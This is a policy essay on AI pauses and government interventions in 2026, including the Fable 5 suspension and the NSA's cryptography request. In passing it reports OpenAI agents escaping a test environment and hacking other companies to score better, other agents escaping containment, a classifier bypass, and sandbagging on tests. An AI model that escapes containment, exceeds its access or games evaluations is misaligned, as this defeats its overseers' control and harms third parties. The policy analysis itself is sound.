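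If fear of the virus caused the rise in support, a leader who pauses AI will get a similar rise only if voters are frightened of AI. In March 2020, voters had seen film of overflowing Italian hospitals. An evaluator's test result can't frighten them in the same way, and the government may have classified it. Leaders who want public support therefore have a reason to publish at least the outline of the danger and to keep the pause short. They may also be tempted to wait for an incident that voters can see, by which time a pause could be too late.

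### AI companies that ask for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200, some from senior executives. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

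A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training as a result.

Some company leaders then went further than the letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, publicly agreed.

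Some AI company bosses have asked for a slowdown, which should make it easier for a leader to accept a recommendation to pause. Their companies can't easily dismiss an evaluator's worries as absurd, and a president who ordered a pause could share the blame with them if it turned out to be needless.

Trump did not take the opportunity. He and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The suspicion of self-interest is fair, because a pause that binds everyone would keep the leading companies in front and stop smaller rivals from catching up. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro suggested that their company could slow down or pause if other companies did the same, a condition that protects Anthropic's position.

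But the condition doesn't prove bad faith. A company that sincerely fears its own technology would also want its rivals to stop, for the same reason as the countries in the table. If it stopped alone, it would lose customers and staff to less careful companies and might prevent nothing. A frightened company and a greedy one would both ask for a pause that binds everyone, so the request is little evidence of a company's motives.

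The sacrifices companies make without a guarantee from their rivals are better evidence of which pauses they support. OpenAI's pause after the hacking incident and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were both costly. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without any such guarantee. These decisions suggest that the companies support some pauses that don't bind their rivals. The sacrifices were small, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous abilities by two or three days.

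OpenAI's politics were also inconsistent. Altman said the company had helped word *Pacing the Frontier*, but its president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to the main super PAC for light regulation. By October, Brockman had dropped a planned second donation of $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Agreeing to slow down is easier than agreeing how to measure a slowdown. Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that labs set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan may well be right, but each company has an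 interest in a measure that puts its own next model under the limit. A government institute could choose one with less of a conflict of interest.

Many businesses haven't asked for a slowdown and would lose from one. Nvidia sells chips to most of the developers, and investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave Leading the Future $25 million each, have bet on rapid growth. A leader who listened to Amodei and Altman would still get angry complaints from such businesses and investors.

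Voluntary slowdowns might even reduce the pressure on governments to act. In September, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the labs to agree on a pace among themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). If the labs did so, a president could call the problem solved. The White House was already relying on voluntary self-policing that month, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and in October it set up a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Competition law may also stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products unless the government permits it, so even a voluntary deal could need a leader's help.

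### The argument that pause campaigns backfire

Some people who take the risks of AI seriously think that campaigning for a pause makes good policy less likely. Leicht wrote *Press Play To Continue* soon after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. He observed that the idea appealed to the left of one party and the populist right of the other, a combination that seldom gets a bill through the Senate. Moderates could show they were sensible by condemning it. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, did so within hours, and Leicht quotes the words "idiocy" and "China First" from their attacks.

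Leicht worries more about a campaign for a pause succeeding than failing. People who worry about jobs, water, rich technology companies and human extinction would all have to support the same bill, and those worried about extinction have the least political influence. He expects that politicians rushing to act before an election would pass the popular parts and leave the international treaty for later. American AI companies would stop, and the chips, money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no say. He thinks this would be worse for safety than no pause, because private companies in democracies currently lead the field and a restarted industry might look very different.

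His political forecast has had mixed results. He wrote that no friendly moderates were offering a gentler version of the idea, but by the summer the heads of the leading labs were offering something close to one. The midterms fit his other prediction better, since opposition to data centres was the anti-AI cause that won votes.

Much of Leicht's criticism doesn't apply to advice from a testing institute. An evaluator who reports that a model can take over a power network isn't part of a coalition and doesn't need to win over people who dislike data centres. Moderates would also find it harder to call a government's own scientists extremists. But the leader who receives the advice would face the temptation Leicht describes, to announce a quick national halt and put off the harder talks with other countries. An institute could make that less tempting by stating in its recommendation which foreign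 developers would also have to stop, and how much of the danger would remain if they didn't.

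## Two US government interventions in 2026: the Fable 5 suspension and the cryptography request

The US government stopped AI work at least twice in 2026, so industry and the race with China don't always decide the matter. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. By November the NSA, the government's main code-breaking agency, had reportedly got three companies to pause research on breaking encryption.

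### From Amazon's warning to a worldwide shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fable 5 was open to the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

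Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, soon found a way round Fable 5's guardrails. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials, and they encouraged him to speak directly to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy did so the same day, and that he stressed he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed users could remove the guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

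Accounts of what happened next differ. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* relays a Politico report that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says the company got a call at 1 p.m. on Friday giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at about 5.30 p.m., and Fable's users had lost access by 10 p.m.

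Lutnick had used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's other models kept working (Quartz, 2026). *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

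The type of letter Lutnick sent helps explain the speed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler confirmed there had been no review across government.

Reversing the decision took longer. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its most advanced models, which security experts thought might be impossible. The government settled for less, and on 26 June it let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable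 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

### What each side said about the bypass

White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's account in a public post, summarised in The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*. Sacks wrote that a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the problem, and that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls.

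Another official, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, complained that the company hadn't taken the request seriously enough. President Trump had signed his executive order on testing AI models only a week before the release, and several sources told Fox that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be its first test. Fox also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a bypass that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

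Anthropic's account of the bypass is much milder. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, including some of its own older ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code.

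Anthropic explained the bypass by how it had set up its classifiers, which deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless to make dangerous ones less likely to get through. A user can therefore bypass a classifier without getting anything that helps an attacker. Anthropic thought Amazon's researchers had done this, because they had obtained only routine help with defending software.

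Outsiders mostly agreed with Anthropic that the problem Amazon found was small, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it look that way. The abilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that many of the security experts who had seen the research thought the government had overreacted.

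The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic cooperated. A source close to the company told Fox that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and hadn't received any details in the first call. But Lau and colleagues report that Amodei refused to withdraw the models because he thought a narrow bypass did not justify it. Both accounts could be accurate if officials wanted the model offline first and Anthropic wanted to see the evidence first.

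### Who recommended the suspension, and who ordered it

Amazon supplied the finding, but it isn't known whether Jassy asked the government to stop the model or only reported a problem. The NSA confirmed that the bypass was possible, but there is no account of whether it also recommended restrictions. Lutnick issued the order after talks that also involved Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Sy and Hudgins report that the president agreed to the order.

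It is unclear whether CAISI examined Fable 5 before 9 June, or what it concluded if it did, although Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The executive order was only seven days old, so nobody could have completed a 30-day review under it.

Kessler's testimony added to the confusion. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for such analysis. He may have meant that CAISI assessed the bypass before Lutnick sent the letter, though S&P Global reported no such assessment, or he may only have been describing CAISI's usual role.

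CAISI's documented role came afterwards. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of the findings, and officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. If the account is accurate, and CAISI already held that view on 12 June, political leaders stopped a model that their own testers thought well protected. Most worries about political override concern the opposite case, in which leaders refuse to stop.

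Based on the available evidence, political officials acted on a company's report, which the NSA had taken about a day to check. CAISI may have advised them, but its only confirmed contribution was testing the safeguards.

### The cost of the suspension and the blame for it

Critics blamed the government for intervening, not for having let Anthropic release the model. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter arguing that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems "without any real risk to justify it". The government's own security staff may also have lost access. Defense One (2026) relayed an official's claim that the NSA's red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos, but Lau and colleagues cited reports that the NSA kept its access under a waiver.

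Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued the government over what it called "existential" harm to its developers in Canada. Four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the order. Christopher Padilla, an export-control official under George W. Bush, thought the government's approach was chaotic and pointed out that the same bureau was allowing companies to sell advanced AI chips to China.

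On 3 August five Democratic senators sent a longer complaint to six senior officials. In the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they accepted that the government might have been responding to a real danger and agreed that it could not be passive, but they objected to how it had acted. They warned that customers who couldn't predict when officials would cut off an American model might choose a Chinese one. They pointed out that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension, although that doesn't prove the suspension caused the rise. They also asked which agencies judged a model's risk, what part CAISI played, and how a company could challenge a decision.

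The officials suffered little, and there are no reports that anyone lost a job over the suspension. Kessler faced awkward questions at a budget hearing where his bureau was seeking a 147% increase in enforcement funding. Bessent was still Treasury Secretary in November. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, but nothing published connects his resignation to Fable 5.

In the earlier blame model, F is the blame for a stop that looks needless, and it was low for these officials. But they were powerful and had the president's support, and an evaluator who had urged the same order might have been easier to blame. Much of the criticism was about secrecy and the lack of clear rules, so the officials might have been blamed even less if they had explained the suspension better.

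The suspension did much more harm to Anthropic, which lost its newest product for 18 days while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), open hostility from the government could have endangered that sale. This gave the company a reason to settle whether or not it thought the order was justified, so its new safeguards and promises are not an admission that Fable 5 was dangerous.

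### Whether the suspension was a false alarm

Anthropic and the NSA both accepted that the bypass worked. Whether it was dangerous depends partly on what counts as a danger. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards a government could use. Under the first, it restricts a model only if the model gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Under the second, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too.

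Anthropic's comparison makes the alarm look false under the first standard, because suspending Fable 5 did little to stop anyone exploiting those flaws if people could do the same with several weaker models. The comparison is irrelevant under the second standard, which Hoefer takes seriously because no government can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that the ability is new could mean acting too late. But a government that applied the second standard consistently would have had to restrict the weaker models too.

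The officials' better argument was about future risk. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report had convinced them that people would soon find more serious ways round Fable 5's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that Anthropic itself thought the model too dangerous to release without those safeguards. Weaker models could match Amazon's results, but that doesn't address the officials' concern, because a complete bypass would have let users do far more than Amazon's researchers had.

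Anthropic reported that nobody had found a complete bypass by 30 June, but that doesn't show whether officials were right to fear one. The model had been out of public use for most of that time, and the result is about as consistent with an estimated 5% chance of a bypass as with an estimated 0.1% chance.

The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. The claim is disputed. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic has said they never raised the matter with it. If the suspicion was correct, the order would look much wiser, because the danger was already real.

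CAISI tested Fable 5's original safeguards, so outsiders could learn more about this alarm than about most. Those results, the NSA's review and Amazon's report would together show whether the bypass gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, as Fox reported, or only to routine work, as Anthropic maintained. However, no public version of CAISI's results or the NSA's review has appeared.

On the public evidence, the suspension was probably a false alarm about what Amazon had found. Officials also feared a worse bypass, and nobody can confidently call that fear a false alarm. Even if the government published all its records, they would not show what attackers would have discovered in those 18 days.

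### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

The second intervention was quieter. Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that take too long to solve. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on this kind of mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies hadn't broken the main forms of encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

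All three companies paused, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had reportedly been holding back since October, and Google had nearly stopped its research in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The public learned of the NSA's request to the companies the next day, when the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their research in response to it.

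Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded on 5 December with a joint statement that announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

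This sounds like an objection to a pause, but a company can comply with a request it disagrees with. The statement also described testing models' code-breaking abilities before release as normal practice, so the companies may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing some safety tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more supportive in a podcast released the next day. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and thought the government was right to decide how such research should proceed.

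There is better public evidence of danger in the cryptography case than in the Fable 5 case. The companies found the weaknesses themselves and had no commercial reason to exaggerate them to the government. They are also moving their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, and the expense of doing so suggests they believe the problem is real.

It is less clear that a pause was the right response. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography, and Chinese researchers hadn't slowed down, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of it. On the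 other hand, a pause delays discoveries that could be stolen from the company.

The NSA also had a conflict of interest. It protects American secrets but breaks other countries' codes, so it might want to keep a new attack for itself. Geo News reported that the agency was considering rules that would give it the first look at important findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. Its public warning suggests that it did not want to keep the attack for itself, because a weakness is less useful to spies once everyone has been urged to replace the vulnerable encryption. Still, the NSA could have wanted both to protect American secrets and to use the attack against other countries.

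Outside experts had little information to judge the pause by. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, had by then issued one statement with no technical details. As Soghoian (2026) understood it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, and anyone who spoke out risked losing access to the biggest event in their field. So a cryptographer who thought the pause was a mistake would have had a reason to keep quiet, even without fear of losing a job.

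Some of this secrecy was defensible. The warning on 2 December was vague and reassuring, but the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell dramatically. Publishing a detailed technical case for a halt might have caused more panic and helped attackers.

### What the two cases show about a future pause

| | Fable 5 suspension | Cryptography request |
|---|---|---|
| Who first reported the danger | Amazon, about Anthropic's model | The companies doing the research |
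| Who called for the stop | Political officials, after the NSA confirmed the bypass | The NSA |
| Legal force | Binding export controls | A request with no known penalty |
| Publicity | Anthropic announced the order the same day | Secret until press reports in December |
| Result | Both models taken offline worldwide; Mythos 5 partly restored after 14 days, controls lifted after 18 | Three companies reportedly paused one line of research |

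The difference in legal force may be smaller than it looks. By the time the NSA made its request, the companies had probably all seen what happened when Anthropic refused a voluntary withdrawal. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". In late June OpenAI had already agreed to a limit it hadn't planned, releasing GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), no earlier American model had faced such a request before release.

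Hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole reason the government stopped Fable 5, because within two weeks the government was restricting a competitor too. The earlier dispute over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models may well have made officials less patient, though Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks rejected any connection.

American leaders have therefore been willing to stop AI work at least once, contrary to the sceptical claim that they never would. Officials shut down a leading company's best product about a day after hearing of a problem, despite the cost to business and a president who wanted to win the race with China. There may be other cases, since VandeHei reports that the government has quietly rejected or pulled back several models, which he compares to a secret system of regulation.

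Rivalry with China also worked in favor of stopping. In the cryptography case, officials wanted a halt partly because they feared that China would steal the results, and the controls on Fable 5 applied specifically to foreigners. A president may find it easier to stop something that an enemy could steal or use than to stop American companies on the grounds that their own models might escape control.

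Neither intervention paused the whole industry. The order against Anthropic left its competitors free to sell their models. The cryptography request came closer because it covered three rivals, which reduced the risk that one would fall behind the others by stopping. But it covered only one subject, and the companies could keep training and releasing models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Neither case began with a published recommendation from government scientists. Jassy ran one of the world's largest companies and could speak to the Treasury Secretary within hours, access that a CAISI evaluator with the same evidence would not have had. In the cryptography case, the companies brought the warning themselves. The two cases don't show whether a government evaluator would have raised the alarm if no company had.

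The NSA's request is still the best evidence that technical officials will ask for a halt, although the NSA has tens of thousands of staff and far more influence than CAISI. It also asked in private, so few people could have accused it of a false alarm if the research had turned out to be harmless. That may have made it easier to ask, but it also meant that most outside cryptographers could not dispute the reasons until the research had been stopped for weeks.

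## Rules that could protect a recommendation to pause

Governments could make it safer for evaluators to recommend a pause and riskier for leaders to suppress that advice. Six kinds of rule might help, and other fields have tried versions of most of them.

The earlier model of an official who fears blame allows a rough comparison of these rules. The official who never called for a pause expected blame of 10 if a pause looked needless (F) and 20 for a missed danger (M), with a 30% chance of being traced (a) and a 20% chance that people would recognise a justified pause (r). These numbers are invented, so they show only the direction and rough size of a rule's effect, not what a real official would do.

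### Limits fixed before the test

A government can announce in advance which test result will lead to a halt. For example, a developer might have to delay release if its model took control of the copied power network in more than 10 of 20 runs. The evaluator would report a number, as evaluators already do, and would not have to argue that the company should stop. To produce a pause rather than a suspension of one developer, the rule could stop all the leading developers once models from two of them had exceeded the limit.

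A fixed limit lowers F, because people angry about a needless halt can blame the limit and the ministers who chose it. It also raises a, since anyone who hides a result above the limit has broken a known rule. If F fell from 10 to 2 and a rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the official's threshold would fall from "never" to 11%.

American stock exchanges already stop trading automatically for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and none of the halts required a politician's approval.

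The exchanges have also moved the limit. In October 1997 a fall of about 7% closed the New York market early. Many people thought the halt was unnecessary, and within months the exchange raised its first limit to 10%. Regulators later lowered it to 7%. Political leaders could move an AI limit just as easily. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, officials set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" in a classified process, so outsiders might never notice a change.

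The EU's AI Act sets a milder limit. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to stop anything. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so the Commission can also apply these duties to models below the limit on other grounds.

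After the Fable 5 suspension, Hoefer pointed out that the US government had a unit that could test models but no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. He warned that one-off decisions can add up to a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

A limit can also fail without anyone changing it. A developer that knows the test can train its model to do badly on it. Worse, the model may be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to test for, as with the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. Evaluators would still need to be free to recommend a halt in such cases, but a fixed limit could make that harder. The developer would reply that its model had passed every government test, and the evaluator would seem to be making up new rules.

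### Comply or explain

A *comply or explain* rule requires a decision-maker either to follow a recommendation or to give public reasons for refusing. Under such a rule, a minister could not silently ignore a memo recommending a pause.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's whole financial system, can't give orders, so it sends recommendations to governments and regulators, who must report what they have done or justify doing nothing. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it tells the Council, where the EU's governments meet. In 2016 the board publicly warned eight countries about risks from housing and household debt. Three years later it sent formal recommendations to six of them, so the warnings evidently hadn't been enough.

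American aviation has a similar rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, has no power over airlines or manufacturers. When it sends the Transportation Secretary a recommendation, the Secretary must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal in detail, and the public can read the reply.

Publication makes a missed danger easier to trace. If *a* rose from 0.3 to 0.9, an official who would never have recommended a pause would do so at a threshold of 50%. But publication also exposes the evaluator to blame when the danger isn't real. If *F* doubled at the same time, the threshold would be 91%, and the rule would achieve very little. An institute could reduce this problem by publishing recommendations in its own name, without naming its staff.

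The rule would change a leader's incentives more. In the earlier example, burying a correct warning was safer only because investigators would probably never find the memo. If everyone knew about the memo from the start, the leader would gain nothing by staying silent.

Ninety days is too long for a model that its developer plans to release in three weeks. A minister could take the whole period and let the release go ahead without refusing the recommendation to pause. A rule for AI would need to either set a deadline of a few days or keep the model off the market until the minister replied.

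Secrecy could make the rule useless. The European Systemic Risk Board decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation, and publication requires a two-thirds vote. The EU's scientific panel on AI must publish its opinions except where they would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's "strategic interests". A finding that a model can break into power companies involves all three. A better rule would always require the government to publish the fact that the institute had recommended a halt, and let it withhold only the details.

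### Joint alerts from the EU's scientific panel

If a group of experts recommends a halt together, a leader can't easily single one of them out. But splitting the blame equally doesn't change the threshold at which experts who care only about blame would recommend a halt. With 31 experts, each faces a thirty-first of F for a false alarm and a thirty-first of M for a missed one, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

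The effect is much larger for experts who also care about the public. An official who cared slightly (w = 0.1 in the earlier formula) had a threshold of 56%. If 31 such people shared the blame, and each voted as though their vote would decide the matter, the threshold would fall to about 4%.

The EU AI Act created a panel of this kind. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers to warn about AI. Members can't work for a company that supplies AI models. Their strongest power is to issue a qualified alert.

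Members can start preparing an alert without a request from the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the Union, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all members, or 31 votes on a full panel. Twenty members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse.

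The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert or close it. But it can ask the panel for more information at any point, and it doesn't have to treat the alert as complete until it gets an answer.

If the office acts, the Commission can use its powers over developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as designed to escalate, from demanding documents to requesting a recall. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. The maximum is €15 million even for a company with hardly any revenue, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

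The Commission doesn't have to use any of these powers. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 itself provides only that the Commission "may" respond. The regulation also doesn't require the AI Office to tell the expert panel why it has closed an alert, although the office must give reasons when it refuses a request for information.

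The Commission can also settle with the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests a measure, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. FirstEnergy avoided a shutdown at Davis-Besse by making a similar offer. A binding promise may well be the best outcome, but it gives managers who dislike confrontation an attractive way to avoid it. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, reports that the AI Office prefers to start with an even gentler "technical compliance dialogue".

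The Commission's public accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026 mention no qualified alert. The panel may have issued one that wasn't published, because the publication rules cover "opinions or recommendations" and don't mention alerts by name.

The panel has had little time to send alerts. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission was planning to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the AI Office gained full powers. The experts were appointed only two months before that year ended, so nobody could have sent an alert for most of it.

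The panel has since had an obvious occasion to issue an alert. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about the summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. It then suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, any effects on the EU, and the changes they had made. The office was already investigating, so an alert might have added nothing.

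Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Each alert concerns a particular model, so a panel that wanted a pause would have to persuade the Commission to act against each leading developer in turn.

### Job protection and formal dissent

Protecting advisers' jobs lowers S, the punishment for speaking at all. In the earlier example, where leaders follow the adviser's advice only one time in ten, removing the punishment lowered the adviser's threshold from "never" to 16%.

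A long, non-renewable term gives advisers the most protection, because they have no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single term of eight years. The EU's AI experts serve only two years, after which the Commission chooses whether to keep them. The Commission can dismiss them early for breaking the rules on independence or secrecy, but the regulation doesn't list issuing an unwelcome alert as a reason for dismissal.

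American law now makes it hard to stop the president from firing the head of an agency that gives orders. Congress could instead place a purely advisory AI institute in the legislative branch, as it did with its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president can't fire the GAO's head, who serves a single 15-year term. An AI institute there would be better protected from the White House, but companies and the NSA might be less willing to share secrets with it.

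Junior staff need a way to object without going to the press. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, any employee can file a "differing professional opinion" against a decision. Colleagues who had no part in the decision examine the objection, a senior manager answers it in writing, and the employee can appeal. An evaluator could use a similar process if a director removed the word "pause" from a memo. The written objection would raise the director's risk of blame, because investigators could later see who had overruled whom.

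The three people who had favoured shutting Davis-Besse never filed a formal objection. An employee who files one becomes an official dissenter, and many people who put the chance of danger at 30% won't do that. An institute could instead ask everyone who worked on a test to write down their own estimate of the danger before the team discussed it, so that nobody would have to volunteer to disagree.

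The State Department's Dissent Channel, set up in 1971 during the Vietnam War, has had other limits. About 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against Trump's travel ban in January 2017, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go". In July 2021, diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse quickly, a month before it did. When Congress later demanded their cable, Secretary of State Antony Blinken resisted handing it over, partly because publicity might discourage other dissenters. That concern was reasonable, but a leader who wanted to hide a correct warning could give the same reason.

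### Shorter and cheaper pauses

People are likely to forgive a false alarm more easily if it cost little. If a shorter halt cut F from 10 to 1, the official's threshold would fall from "never" to 16%. A shorter halt also lowers C, its cost to society, so more such halts would be worth ordering.

A government could make every halt expire after two weeks unless a minister renewed it. Officials would be asking for time to repeat a test, which is easier to defend than asking an industry to stop indefinitely. Investors would also know when the halt was due to end. Some problems can be fixed in little more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new safeguard and got Fable 5 back online within 18 days of the suspension.

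A short halt isn't long enough to learn how to control a model that deceives its developer. It would cost less than a longer halt but also prevent less harm, and officials would have to renew it repeatedly, facing new blame each time.

Practice runs could also make a pause less disruptive. In October 2014, senior American and British finance officials met in Washington to rehearse the failure of a large international bank. Governments and AI companies could rehearse a halt to settle who calls whom, which computers stop and how to check that they have stopped. The Fable 5 suspension showed that a company can withdraw a model in an evening. Stopping training at several rivals at once, and proving to each that the others had stopped, would be much harder.

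A real pause could serve as practice for the next one, but it could also make the next one less likely. If the first pause seemed pointless, its opponents would be better organised the second time and could cite it as an example.

Compensation instead moves the cost of a pause from developers to taxpayers, who each lose too little to complain loudly. The total cost to society doesn't fall. Many governments pay farmers for healthy birds that officials order destroyed during a bird flu outbreak, which gives farmers less reason to hide an infection. An AI developer that expected compensation might likewise be more willing to share a frightening result.

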